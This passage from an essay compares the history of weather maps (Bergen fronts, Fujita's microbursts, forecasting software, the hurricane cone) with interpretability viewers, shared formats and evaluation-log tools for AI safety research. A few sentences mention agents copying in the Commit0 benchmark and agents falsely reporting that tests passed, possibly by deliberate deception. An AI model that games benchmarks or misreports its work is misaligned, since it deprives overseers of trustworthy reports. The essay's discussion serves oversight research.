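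Bjerknes had inferred the slope of the fronts mostly from theory, and the original maps could not confirm it. In 1922 he used data from mountain observatories in the Alps to verify that the sloping boundaries existed up to 3,000 meters. Balloons later carried instruments higher. Eliassen describes how a Belgian team launched 31 balloons over three days in December 1928, as two cyclones passed over Europe. The team recovered 25 of the balloons, and Bjerknes used the recordings from them to describe waves in the winds far above the fronts.

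The Bergen school was less successful at explaining why cyclones form. Its maps correctly showed that fronts and cyclones occur together, but they did not establish which caused the other. The school held that the front comes first and that a cyclone grows on it because the boundary is unstable. Schultz, Bosart and colleagues (2018) say in *Extratropical Cyclones* that many later studies of this kind of instability failed to provide fully persuasive support for that explanation. In the late 1940s, Jule Charney and Eric Eady showed that small disturbances can grow into cyclones wherever temperature changes steadily with latitude, even without a front. When Norman Phillips simulated such a disturbance in 1956, structures resembling fronts developed as it grew. The Bjerknes Centre, a climate research center in Bergen, notes that meteorologists also observed cyclones that formed without a clear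 front and then produced one.

Bergen's forecasters used the discovery at once. According to a report printed on the journal page where Bjerknes's paper begins, the accuracy of the summer's forecasts rose from 83.7% in July 1918 to 86.3% in August and 92% in September, mainly because forecasters relied increasingly on the steering line after mid-August. But the forecasters may just have gained experience, or September's weather may have been easier to predict, and three monthly averages are too few to rule out either explanation.

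Meteorologists elsewhere took longer to accept the method. According to Schultz and colleagues, the Austrian meteorologist Heinrich Ficker praised the Bergen school's clear diagrams and short names in 1923 but denied that it had produced a radically new theory. In the United States, Alfred Henry, who edited the journal that had published Bjerknes's paper, objected that the country would need many more stations to match the density of Norway's network. The method became well established there only after people trained in Bergen took over the Weather Bureau and several university departments in the late 1930s and 1940s.

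### Fujita and the microburst

Tetsuya "Ted" Fujita discovered a much smaller pattern over decades of work. In 1947 he recorded a thunderstorm from a mountain in Japan and mapped it at ten-minute intervals. The pressure record from a single station showed only a brief peak, but the maps showed an area of high pressure with air spreading out from it. Fujita inferred that air was descending in the middle of the storm.

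Fujita sent his work to Horace Byers at the University of Chicago, whose team had separately discovered these downdrafts in a large government project. Fujita told Rotunno (1988), in *Interview of T. T. Fujita*, that Byers said the project had spent millions of dollars on the discovery. Fujita's analysis had cost $100 at most. Byers invited Fujita to Chicago, and he arrived in 1953.

On April 3, 1974, more than 140 tornadoes struck the American South and Midwest. Fujita surveyed the damage from the air and noticed a place where hundreds of trees had fallen outward from a center, rather than in the swirling pattern tornadoes usually leave. Henson (2014), in *Tornadoes, microbursts, and silver linings*, says that Fujita compared the pattern to water from a garden hose pointed straight at the ground. He concluded that a concentrated blast of descending air had hit the ground and spread out.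 He eventually attributed about 15% of the 2,598 miles of damage he mapped to such winds.

He had seen a similar pattern in 1945 while helping to survey the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where broken trees pointed away from the center of the explosion, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Singing for the pine trees are stormy winds*.

On June 24, 1975, Eastern Airlines Flight 66 crashed during a thunderstorm while approaching Kennedy Airport in New York, killing 113 people. The airline asked Fujita to investigate. He studied the flight recorder, reports from pilots who had landed around the same time, and readings from a wind instrument at the airport, and concluded that a strong downdraft had caused the crash. He called this kind of wind a downburst, and later called small ones microbursts.

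Many meteorologists disagreed. They knew that thunderstorms contained downdrafts, but most expected them to weaken greatly before reaching the ground. Some said Fujita had merely renamed an ordinary downdraft. He also published most of this work in project reports and conference proceedings instead of peer-reviewed journals, and his analyses relied on unstated assumptions.

Storms in northern Wisconsin on July 4, 1977, gave Fujita much more evidence. His *Manual of Downburst Identification for Project NIMROD* (1978) reports that mapping from a low-flying aircraft revealed at least 25 places where the wind had spread outward.

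These patterns are easy to miss from the ground. In one of the Wisconsin downbursts, the direction of the fallen trees changed by about 5 degrees per mile. Across a field a quarter of a mile wide, the difference would be just over 1 degree, so the trees would look as if a straight wind had felled them. On a map of the whole area, the fallen trees formed a fan. Fujita argued that people would see "straight-line winds" whenever they looked at an area at least ten times smaller than the spreading wind.

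Ordinary weather stations were too far apart to map the winds in a microburst. Fujita calculated that stations 100 miles apart could map a cyclone 1,000 miles across, but a microburst would require stations about an eighth of a mile apart. At that spacing, an area 100 miles square would need about 640,000 stations. Aerial photographs were a practical substitute because the fallen trees and crops showed the wind's direction at thousands of points.

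Fujita also found four spreading patterns in a map of trees that a storm had felled in 1948. He thought they were probably microbursts. The map was published in 1950, which suggests that a pattern can be in print for decades before someone recognizes its importance.

Damage maps could show wind direction only at the ground and only after a storm. In 1978 Fujita and researchers from the National Center for Atmospheric Research began Project NIMROD in northern Illinois with three Doppler radars. A Doppler radar measures how fast raindrops and other particles are moving toward or away from it. In a microburst, air on the near side moves toward the radar while air on the far side moves away. The researchers detected their first microburst on May 29 and about 50 by the end of the project, according to *Discovery of Microbursts Leads to Safer Air Travel*, an account by the US National Science Foundation,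 which funded the work. In a 1982 project near Denver, with the radars closer together, Fujita identified more than 180 microbursts.

Accounts differ on when the dispute ended. Henson says the field projects quickly convinced skeptics. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, the argument continued until 1985, when a jumbo jet crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth. Its digital recorder stored more kinds of data than older recorders did, and Fujita used these data to show that a microburst had caused the crash.

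Aviation authorities responded to the danger of microbursts by introducing special training for pilots and installing Doppler radars at major airports. Scientists estimate that before these radars, microbursts had caused as many as 20 major airline accidents and more than 500 deaths. Henson wrote in 2014 that the last major US accident attributed to a sudden change in wind had happened in 1995.

Fujita's case is therefore strongest on the second and fourth of the four questions. He started with a hypothesis, since he already knew about downdrafts and had seen a starburst pattern in 1945. The new idea was that a small downdraft could reach the ground with enough force to flatten a forest or bring down an airliner. Fujita also saw the 1974 starburst from a plane before he mapped it. The maps showed how often the pattern occurred and how far it extended. A table listing the directions and coordinates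 of fallen trees would have contained the same information, and a program could have searched it for spreading winds, but only after someone had defined what to look for.

### Detailed observations and simpler drawings

All three discoveries required observations that could be compared across locations. Galton sent all his observers the same form, and the Bergen forecasters used a network of regular stations. Fujita graded damage on a scale he had introduced in 1971, and his 1978 manual showed how to apply it to downbursts. Without a common standard, a boundary on a map might only reflect differences between groups of observers.

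The Bergen school and Fujita also needed more closely spaced observations than an ordinary weather map provided, but seeing the patterns still required simplifying the data. Galton redrew 93 crowded maps as small panels, Bjerknes reduced the winds around many cyclones to two lines, and Fujita combined the directions of individual trees into a flow covering several miles. Each simplification left out information and required judgment, and even trained analysts sometimes disagree about where to draw a front.

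Later evidence could correct these judgments because it came from sources other than the original maps. Mountain observatories and balloons measured air that Bjerknes's ground stations could not reach, and radar measured winds while they were blowing. There was no comparable new instrument to test Galton's theory, but the theory made a prediction about another hemisphere.

### Places on Earth and positions on a projection

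Each point on a weather map corresponds to a place on Earth. A flat map distorts the globe, but a known formula relates each point to a latitude and longitude, so anyone can correct for the distortion or take another instrument to the same place. In a t-SNE or UMAP projection, the axes have no meaning of their own, and different settings or another random start can move a group to the other side of the page.

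Galton's discovery would make no sense on a t-SNE projection, because his anticyclone was distinguished from a cyclone by the direction of its spiral. t-SNE arranges points to match, as closely as possible, how near they are to each other in the original data. Rotating or flipping the picture doesn't change which points are near each other, so a mirror image is just as good a solution as the original, even though it reverses the direction of every spiral.

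Empty space is also easier to interpret on a weather map than on an activation atlas. Galton had hardly any readings from France for December 1861, but there was still air over the country, and he could reasonably estimate its pressure from stations on either side. On an activation atlas, a point halfway between two cells may not correspond to any activation that the network can produce.

Projections also have no equivalent of Fujita's calculation that stations should be an eighth of a mile apart. He could compare the spacing of his observations with the width of a microburst because both were distances on the ground. A researcher can't work out how many more examples to collect from the size of a cluster on a t-SNE map.

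Some maps of networks have one meaningful axis. In the plots Carter and colleagues used to compare two classes of image, the horizontal position measured a difference in attribution, and only the vertical position came from t-SNE.

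## How display software becomes shared infrastructure

Galton and Bjerknes worked from maps drawn by hand, but meteorologists now rely on display software and standards that many countries share. AI safety researchers have started to share software too. Most of it is only a few years old, and a handful of people maintain some of the most important tools.

### From NCAR Graphics to NinJo

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado developed NCAR Graphics in the late 1960s. *Visualization in Meteorology*, a survey by Rautenhaus, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), describes it as the earliest display software made specifically for meteorology. NCAR's researchers used a cathode ray tube to draw contour lines from a simulated atmosphere, and made animated films in the 1970s.

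The University of Wisconsin-Madison began developing McIDAS, a workstation system for viewing weather observations, in 1973. In the mid-1980s its developers added a terminal for stereoscopic 3D pictures. William Hibbard, who experimented with these pictures, reported that they did not show clearly enough where things were in space, which he called the "location problem". The computer could also take several hours to redraw a picture after an adjustment.

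Faster graphics hardware removed the wait around 1990, when Hibbard and colleagues developed an interactive program called Vis5D. It could draw wind paths, surfaces joining points of equal value, and contour lines on a slice through the atmosphere. It became a major 3D tool in meteorology. The German Climate Computing Center used it, and a US government laboratory built a forecasting system on it.

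Development of Vis5D stopped in the early 2000s. By then, Hibbard's team had started VisAD, a more general library of display code. Other developers used VisAD to build a new version of McIDAS and the Integrated Data Viewer, which offers many of the same displays as Vis5D. Researchers therefore kept most of what Vis5D could do after its developers had moved on.

Weather forecasters mostly use workstations that combine many kinds of data, because they may consult eight or more types of display even in ordinary weather. One workstation, NinJo, shows several maps side by side and lets users step through time. The weather services of Germany, Switzerland, Denmark and Canada use it, but the United States, Norway and France each have their own system. Even in this mature field, countries share data, symbols and conventions for drawing charts, but many don't share a viewer.

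### Standard symbols and pressure levels

The World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency, prescribes the symbols that weather maps use for observations such as precipitation type and cloud cover. It also sets standard pressure levels for upper-air charts, and its systems distribute observations between countries.

One standard level is 500 hectopascals, roughly half the pressure at sea level. Contour lines on a 500-hectopascal chart show the height at which the pressure falls to that value. A line labeled 552, for example, joins places where the height is 5,520 meters. Forecasters often use this chart to see how air is moving on a large scale.

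Someone who has learned these conventions can read a chart from another country without a key. Common levels also make it easier for a computer to compare forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an ensemble of 51 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. It sorts them into at most six groups by how similar their 500-hectopascal heights are over Europe, then displays the most typical forecast in each group, so forecasters have at most six maps to compare instead of 51.

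People are reluctant to give up a familiar convention, even for something better. Wind barbs, the small feathered lines that show wind speed and direction, may not show small features when software places them at regular intervals. Pilar and Ware, whose work Rautenhaus and colleagues review, kept the barbs but placed them along lines that follow the wind. The new maps showed the small features without requiring meteorologists to learn a new symbol.

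### Why flat maps and scripts lasted

Despite decades of work on 3D displays, forecasters still mainly use flat maps. Rautenhaus and colleagues give several reasons. Forecasters are mostly concerned with how weather moves horizontally, which a flat map shows well. Locations and exact values are also easier to read from a flat map than from a 3D scene. Forecasters train on flat maps, and emergency services and the public are used to them.

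Developers have tried several times to change this. During the 1996 Olympic Games in Atlanta, researchers tested a 3D forecasting tool and concluded that it spared forecasters from interpreting many flat images. Around 2000, the US laboratory that had adopted Vis5D rewrote the program's controls to match the flat-map software that American forecasting offices already used. Forecasters were still reluctant to switch to the new system, D3D, and, as Hibbard had found in the 1980s, they had trouble judging where things were. The developers added a button that switched to an overhead view.

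Forecasters who trained with D3D found it more effective than flat maps, partly because they were less likely to miss something by looking at the wrong level. They especially liked dragging a vertical slice through the atmosphere. The survey reports these opinions but not whether anyone's forecasts became more accurate.

Atmospheric researchers had a different reason to avoid interactive software. They usually make plots by writing a script, a short program that produces the same picture every time it runs on the same data. They can rerun the script on another simulation for a fair comparison, or put the plot straight into a paper. Thomas Nocke, who studies visualization in climate research, found a "mistrust in interactivity" among climate scientists, who worried that adjusting a picture by hand made it arbitrary. Younger scientists were more accepting, but still used interactive displays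 mainly for presentation.

ECMWF's Metview software lets scientists design a plot interactively and then convert it to a script, so they can explore freely and still leave a record that someone else can rerun.

Rautenhaus and colleagues argue that visualization researchers need to demonstrate the benefit of new methods, either in user studies or by applying them to real meteorological questions. For example, forecasters often look at "spaghetti plots", which draw one contour line from every forecast in an ensemble. Several proposed replacements summarize the lines as a shaded band, which is easier to read but hides small details. It is unclear for which tasks those details matter. Rautenhaus and colleagues also recommend adding new methods to software that people already use and teaching them in university courses.

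Progress soon after the survey appears to have been gradual. In *Interactive 3D visual analysis in weather forecasting*, Rautenhaus, Hewson and colleagues (2020) present Met.3D, which keeps flat maps and adds 3D elements to them. They used it to examine the jet stream in a winter storm that struck Germany that February. Met.3D was still a research project with German public funding, and the pandemic had delayed a planned website of regularly updated pictures. The presentation shows what the software can display but does not compare it with flat maps alone.

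### Formats for graphs and transcripts

AI safety has no standards body like the World Meteorological Organization, so its common formats tend to come from whichever tools people adopt first. For example, Anthropic had its own format for attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia adopted a compatible one, defined in its *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*.

A graph file contains the prompt, a list of nodes and a list of links. Each node has a layer, a position in the prompt, a type and a label, and each link has a source, a target and a weight. The file can also record which nodes a user pinned and how they grouped them, so another person can open the same diagram.

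Features need unambiguous addresses, because feature 5 in one layer has nothing to do with feature 5 in another. Files that rely on Neuronpedia's feature pages combine the layer ℓ and the feature's index *i* into one number:

$$n = \frac{(\ell + i)(\ell + i + 1)}{2} + i$$

Feature 5 in layer 3 becomes 8 × 9 / 2 + 5, or 41, while feature 3 in layer 5 becomes 39. No two pairs of layer and feature give the same number, so the software can work backward to the right page. If a developer numbered features differently, the file could still have the correct structure but link its nodes to the wrong pages.

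The shared format has let outsiders build on the graphs. Michael Kenney, a physical scientist, made a tool that loads any compatible graph and looks for small, recurring patterns of connections, a method from systems biology. Lin and colleagues suggest that AI agents would be unlikely to think of borrowing from another field in this way.

However, the format leaves out much of what a reader needs to compare two graphs. A file doesn't have to include the pruning thresholds, which strongly affect how many nodes remain. Labels can be any text, so one person might label a feature "Texas" and another might label the same feature "US states".

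Neuronpedia's newer software comes closer to meteorology's standard pressure levels. In *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026), Lin describes a program that reads and changes activations at 34 standard points in a network, using the same names for models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. This makes it easier to run one experiment on many models, but it doesn't make their activations directly comparable. A pressure of 500 hectopascals is the same physical quantity everywhere, while the hundredth neuron at the same point in two networks usually responds to different things.

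Agent transcripts are easier to standardize. Inspect, the British government's evaluation software, automatically writes a log for every task, either in a compact format called "eval" (the default) or as JSON text. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log* describes commands that read both formats in the same way, or read only the summary at the start of a very large file.

Several of the institute's own tools use these logs, including Scout's scanners and programs for making tables and charts. Transluce's *Inspect* documentation also explains how to import them into Docent. An evaluator can therefore try a different viewer without rerunning the evaluation, which can be expensive. This is part of what Kirgis and colleagues wanted when they called for formats that work together.

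### Distill, Microscope and academic credit

Good interactive displays take a lot of work, and researchers get little academic credit for it. The online journal *Distill*, which published Carter and colleagues' atlas and the early articles on circuits, tried to solve this problem. Its founders hoped that if a journal published interactive articles, universities and employers would count them as real publications.

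After four years, Distill's volunteer editors no longer believed that interactive articles needed a dedicated journal. In July 2021 they announced a one-year pause and said they might extend it indefinitely. They had found that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while the journal did not sway conservative ones. The lack of a journal also held authors back less than the effort these articles required and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they called for.

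The editors had supplied much of that effort themselves, spending more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles, without pay and on top of their regular jobs. They also had to decide whether to accept articles from authors they had been helping, and critics accused them of publishing too much of their own work. Several volunteers burned out. The editors recommended that authors publish on their own websites instead, and left *Distill*'s page template free for anyone to use. As of July 2026, *Distill* was still not accepting submissions.

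OpenAI launched Microscope, an early browser for neurons, in 2020. The company said the tool had cut the time needed to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds, and that this speed had been essential for discovering some unexpected features. Its links also kept researchers, who were using five versions of InceptionV1, from unknowingly discussing different neurons. Microscope saved outsiders from having to generate the pictures themselves, which could take hundreds of hours of computing on graphics processors.

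OpenAI planned to add other models and techniques within months, and by March 2021 Goh and colleagues had added CLIP. There seems to be no record of later additions or of any announcement from OpenAI about what became of the site. A company can easily afford to run such a site but has little reason to continue once its researchers move on to other models.

### Paying for the tools and maintaining them

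Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in 2023. He paid some of its early bills himself when a three-month grant was running out. The first version included a game in which players explained what neurons responded to. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and by Neuronpedia's own count, half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it helped with only one part of one research question.

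Neuronpedia now lists Anthropic among its supporters, along with three organizations that give or distribute charitable grants: Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Manifund. Anthropic developed several of the methods that Neuronpedia displays, including attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens. Anthropic's support gives outsiders access to these methods, but it may also influence which methods Neuronpedia's small team has time to add.

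The team released Neuronpedia's code in March 2025. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), Lin explains that each collaboration with researchers had depended on the team's limited engineering time. The team postponed most major changes for about two months to clean up and document the code. Lin thought the biggest risk was that outsiders would still find the code too poorly documented or organized to use.

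Anyone can now run a private copy of Neuronpedia or download its data, so the site could survive even if its team stopped working on it. Lin reported that the data exceeded 4 terabytes at the time of the release and included 11 models and over 3 billion recorded activations. By November 2026 the total had passed 5 terabytes. These figures come from Neuronpedia itself and don't measure how much researchers use it.

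Researchers can also get everything on Neuronpedia through its programming interface, which lets their own programs request data or run tests. They can therefore write a script that repeats an analysis exactly. Neuronpedia launched the interface in March 2024 and describes it as the first of its kind.

A few people are responsible for much of this software. The organization behind Neuronpedia also maintains SAELens, a widely used library for training sparse autoencoders. David Chanin, one of its maintainers, is credited with five of the autoencoder sets on Neuronpedia's front page, including those for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. In July 2026, however, Neuronpedia reported a surge of outside contributions to SAELens.

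Transluce depends on donations too. In a fundraising appeal on Manifund, it set a target of $11 million for the year and said that earned revenue supplied about 20% of its funding. It reported that more than 25 organizations had used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and government evaluators. Anthropic used it in safety checks before releasing Claude 4.

The number of organizations is Transluce's own figure, and it doesn't show how often they use Docent or whether they would miss it. Neel Nanda supported the appeal and called Docent influential. Transluce wrote that its most likely failure was moderate success, such as building good tools that attract users but don't fundamentally change how people understand AI systems.

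Inspect most resembles a weather service's workstation, because a government body both develops and uses it. Its developers still update it often. Version 0.3.285, released on October 25, 2026, added a tab for viewing recorded terminal sessions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's release notes, the developers have also fixed a fault that made some incomplete logs appear empty, and the software now reports an error instead. A researcher could easily have taken an empty log to mean that the agent had done nothing, so this kind of routine maintenance can prevent false conclusions.

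### What laboratories keep private

Weather services publish many of their forecasts. When Rautenhaus and colleagues studied the winter storm with Met.3D, they used a forecast that the German Weather Service had made freely available. AI companies rarely give outsiders this kind of access to the internal states of their best models.

Neuronpedia's front page listed 43 models in November 2026, none of them a leading commercial model. It listed no Claude or Gemini models, and its only OpenAI models were GPT-2 Small, the open model gpt-oss-20b and the small Python-writing model. Outsiders can read Anthropic's published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they have to use open models such as Gemma to make their own.

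Companies that do publish a viewer may leave things out. In 2024 OpenAI released a website for exploring features it had found with sparse autoencoders. According to a note on the site, highlighted by the programmer Simon Willison, only 65,536 features were available, and the examples came from a public text collection instead of OpenAI's internal training data. The choice of text can change what a feature appears to represent, as it did for neurons in BERT.

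Companies have legitimate reasons for this secrecy. Training data can be confidential or copyrighted, and detailed access to a model's internals could help competitors copy it. But Transluce argues that the secrecy creates a conflict of interest, because the laboratories that deploy AI systems also do most of the analysis of them in private. Transluce was raising money for a public alternative, so it had an interest in making this argument. Still, outsiders who can't open the same viewer on the same model have no direct way to check a company's interpretation.

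### Cheap interfaces and AI agents

Building an interface has become much less expensive. In 2025 Lin gave Claude Code a single prompt, and it used Neuronpedia's components to build a working app for steering models. By April 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that researchers could often make an interpretability tool for a few dollars with a well-written prompt.

This weakens one argument for shared viewers. A researcher who needs an unusual display no longer has to wait for Neuronpedia's engineers to add it or make do with a general-purpose page. It also reduces the effort of making interactive articles, which *Distill*'s editors blamed for the shortage of them, although someone still has to decide what is worth showing.

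The other requirements have not fallen as much. A new viewer for a large model still needs a computer that can run the model, and it may need terabytes of stored activations. Its author also has to check that the numbers behind the pictures are right, because wrong activations can look as convincing on screen as correct ones. Lin compared interp-engine's output with that of other programs on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other programs. Someone who generates a viewer in an afternoon is unlikely to do this much checking.

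Researchers can also easily lose track of tools that take little work to build. Lin and colleagues launched Interpretability Explorer, a public directory that anyone can add to, after finding that researchers kept asking which tools existed and whether anyone had replicated a particular paper. If researchers make hundreds of small viewers, they will need shared data, formats and links even more, because without them they can't easily check one another's findings.

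AI agents may not need a viewer, because they can request activations through a programming interface or read log files directly. Developers now plan for this. Lin expects people to use interp-engine through their agents by adding one sentence to a prompt. Inspect and Docent both publish an index of their documentation in a format meant for language models. A project that tests agents on the video game *Factorio* has an instruction file, *Inspect AI*, that coding agents can follow to open Inspect logs, extract scores and analyze what other agents did.

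Agents usually analyze data as climate scientists do, by writing scripts that someone can save, read and run again. Clicking through a viewer leaves no such record unless the software keeps one. But a script checks only for what its author thought to include, whereas Zhong and colleagues noticed the copying in Commit0 because a cluster stood out on a map. People also need a way to check an agent's conclusions against the original transcripts, so Docent displays every step of an Analysis Plan.

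Viewers may therefore become more useful for checking an agent's work than for doing the analysis by hand. If so, the most valuable shared parts will be those both people and agents need: reliable data, stable addresses for features and transcripts, and a record of how someone reached a result.

### Where the comparison with weather fails

Forecasters find out every day whether they were right. On March 26, 2015, an ECMWF map indicated extreme winds over large parts of Germany five days later. Storm Niklas brought gale-force winds on March 31. Weather stations measured the wind, so people could check the map without first agreeing on how to interpret it.

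That map showed where the forecast was unusual compared with the forecasting model's normal behavior. To establish what is normal, ECMWF repeatedly runs the model on the past 20 years of weather. When it introduces a new version, it can run that version on the same years, because the atmosphere the model is supposed to represent has not changed.

Interpretability researchers have no independent record of the features they should find in a language model, so some create artificial data with known features. SynthSAEBench-16k, which Chanin added to SAELens, contains about 16,000 synthetic features, so researchers can measure how many a sparse autoencoder recovers. But a good score matters only if real networks resemble the synthetic data, and nobody knows how closely they do.

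Interventions are a better check on real networks, but each result applies to one model, and companies release new models every few months. Neuronpedia's pages for Gemma 2 don't describe the features of Gemma 4, so someone has to train new autoencoders, record new activations and write new labels. A catalog of a model's features can lose most of its value when people stop using the model, whereas meteorologists still use the warm and cold fronts that Bjerknes described in 1919.

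Transcripts, like weather observations, keep roughly the same form over time. Each new model still produces messages, tool calls and results, so a log viewer can outlast the models it was built for. Some conclusions drawn from transcripts are also easy to check. If an agent reports that all its tests passed, a researcher can run the tests again. Inspect's log format therefore has a better chance of becoming lasting infrastructure than any particular collection of interpretability features. It is harder to check why an agent made a false report, since a mistake and a deliberate deception can leave the same transcript.

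## Experiments on how displays help or mislead their users

People can rely on a display for years without anyone checking whether they read it correctly. To check, researchers have to give people the display, set a task with a known answer and count the mistakes. Experiments have revealed similar problems in displays as different as pictures of neurons, hurricane forecasts and color scales. Some newer tests in AI safety measure whether an investigator with a particular tool can discover what is wrong with a model, which is closer to the researchers' real goal.

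### Guessing what activates a neuron

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a unit in the InceptionV1 network responds to. Carter and colleagues had mapped the same network a year earlier. Participants saw reference images that strongly activated one unit and others that activated it as little as possible, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were feature visualizations in one condition and ordinary photographs, intended as a simple baseline, in another.

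The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, the baseline, and 82% of the time with feature visualizations. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing. When they chose correctly, they were also more confident with photographs than with feature visualizations, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

Guessing alone gets half the answers right, so these percentages make both displays seem more informative than they are. Suppose a participant knows the answer on a share *k* of the trials and guesses on the rest. The share of correct answers is then

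$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

On this simple model, participants knew the answer on 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with feature visualizations.

In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts on this kind of network did no better than other participants. When participants saw only one reference image, their accuracy was 73% with a photograph and 65% with a feature visualization. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they would have known it on 46% and 30% of trials. The single-image condition is the closest to reading an activation atlas, which also shows one image in each cell. The match is loose, because an atlas shows averages of activations rather than single units.

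The task gave photographs one advantage, because the test images were also photographs from the same collection and the same extremes of activation. A participant could often look for a similar scene. Feature visualizations might help more with other questions, such as which part of the scene the unit responds to. But the experiment is good evidence that a set of photographs is the better display for predicting responses to real images.

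In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger and more accurate networks are easier to understand. They repeated the task with nine image models and more than 1,900 online workers, who gave over 130,000 responses. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on all of them. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and feature visualizations were again less helpful than photographs.

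The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models. In the original version, the test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. In the harder version, they came from around the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation. These photographs are still extreme, although in a collection of a million, 10,000 would activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were feature visualizations.

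This experiment supports the warning about top examples on feature pages. People who had seen a unit's strongest examples could recognize more of the same, but they understood much less about its ordinary behavior. The experiment tested individual units in image models, so it doesn't show how well people understand language model features. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

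### Confidence without accuracy

Participants in these experiments were more confident with the display that helped them more, but confidence is a poor guide to how much a display helps when people misunderstand what it represents.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists used two tools that explain machine learning models' predictions. One, SHAP, divides a prediction into contributions from each input, such as a person's age or income. The other displays a generalized additive model, which calculates a separate effect for each input and adds the effects together. The researchers watched 11 data scientists use the tools to look for common problems in a model, then surveyed 197 more. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

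The observations show how professionals misread the charts, and the survey suggests that the problem extends beyond a few people. The study is weaker evidence about whether the tools do more harm than good, since someone can misunderstand part of a chart and still use it to find a real fault. The tools are also much simpler than newer displays such as feature browsers and attribution graphs. Users of the newer displays have more to misunderstand, but many are specialists who know how the software works.

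Scientific charts can cause the same problem. *Improving the visual communication of environmental model projections* describes an online survey in which participants read several kinds of charts of projections from a group of environmental models. One chart showed a dot with error bars based on the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the projections vary. Fewer than 10% of participants recognized that they could not read the highest and lowest projections from this chart, because the bars did not extend to those values. Accuracy fell on questions about the highest and lowest values, but ratings of confidence and ease stayed fairly high.

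The chart was one of the best in the survey for other tasks, such as reading a particular value or seeing how uncertainty changed over time. Its familiar, uncluttered design may have encouraged people to answer a question that couldn't be answered from it. The label on a feature page could have a similar effect, because a short phrase such as "how to" is easy to understand even when it describes only part of what activates the feature.

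### The hurricane forecast cone

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a map of each approaching storm with a white cone that widens for times further in the future. To make the version used in 2004, forecasters drew a circle around the storm's predicted position at each forecast time and joined the edges of the circles. The radius of each circle was the average error of forecasts that far ahead over the previous ten years. If 36-hour forecasts had missed by an average of 128 nautical miles, that was the radius of the 36-hour circle.

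The cone shows where the center of the storm might go, but about a third of storm centers leave it. Its width does not depend on the storm's size, so a small storm and an enormous one in the same year have cones of the same width.

Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida*, studied how people used the cone forecast map when Hurricane Charley struck in August 2004. A thin black line down the middle of the cone marked the most likely track, and for more than a day it pointed to Tampa Bay. The storm then turned and hit Punta Gorda, in Charlotte County, about 70 miles to the south. The county had been inside the cone for four days, but many people there had not left.

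In a government survey, 53% of people in the most exposed parts of Tampa Bay said they had evacuated, compared with 31% in similar areas farther south, including Charlotte County. About half of those who stayed in the southern area said they would have left if Charley had seemed likely to hit their location directly. This is consistent with people treating the line as the forecast and ignoring the cone around it. But the survey was not an experiment, and many other things affect evacuation, including official orders, housing and earlier experience of hurricanes. Broad and colleagues do not claim that the map caused people to stay.

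The National Weather Service later asked the public to compare the original map with two alternatives, one without the line and one with colored circles instead of a cone. Of 962 people who responded, 540 preferred the original, 201 the circles and 121 the map without a line. One person complained that they had mentally connected the remaining dots, which defeated the purpose of removing the line. Others thought the alternatives showed a larger area of uncertainty, although all three maps covered the same area. The respondents were volunteers, many probably already interested in hurricane forecasts, and their preferences don't show which map they would have read most accurately.

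In 2016, Ruginski and colleagues asked people to estimate the damage a hurricane would do to an oil rig at various points on a map. Each participant saw one of five displays: three versions of the forecast cone, a single track, or an ensemble of many possible tracks. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) summarize the results in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*. People who saw any of the cones expected more damage at the center of the forecast at a later time than at an earlier one, while those who saw the ensemble expected less. People who saw a cone were also more likely to say that the display showed the storm growing.

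Because damage could depend on either the size or the strength of a storm, Padilla and colleagues ran another experiment that asked about the two separately. They randomly assigned students at the University of Utah to see a cone or an ensemble, and analyzed the answers of 179. At the center of the forecast, students who saw the cone judged the future storm to be 0.69 steps larger on a nine-step scale than those who saw the ensemble. Each step was a 30% increase in size, so the difference was roughly 20%. This difference was only just statistically significant, but a direct question gave clearer results. Of the students who saw the cone, 70% said the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of those who saw the ensemble.

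The cone was also worse at communicating its intended message. Only 39% of the students who saw it said it showed forecasters becoming less certain about the storm's path over time, compared with 53% of those who saw the ensemble. Few of these students had experienced a hurricane, so people in Florida might do better. But the students were randomly assigned to a display, so the experiment provides much better evidence that the cone itself encourages people to mistake uncertainty for the storm's size than the evacuation survey does.

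Someone reading a t-SNE map of a neural network might make a related mistake and assume that a large cluster contains more varied activations than a small one, although t-SNE tends to even out cluster sizes. On both hurricane maps and t-SNE maps, an area can look like a physical extent or a range of variation when it represents something else. The hurricane experiments make the t-SNE mistake plausible but do not measure how often researchers make it.

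### Too much weight on a single track

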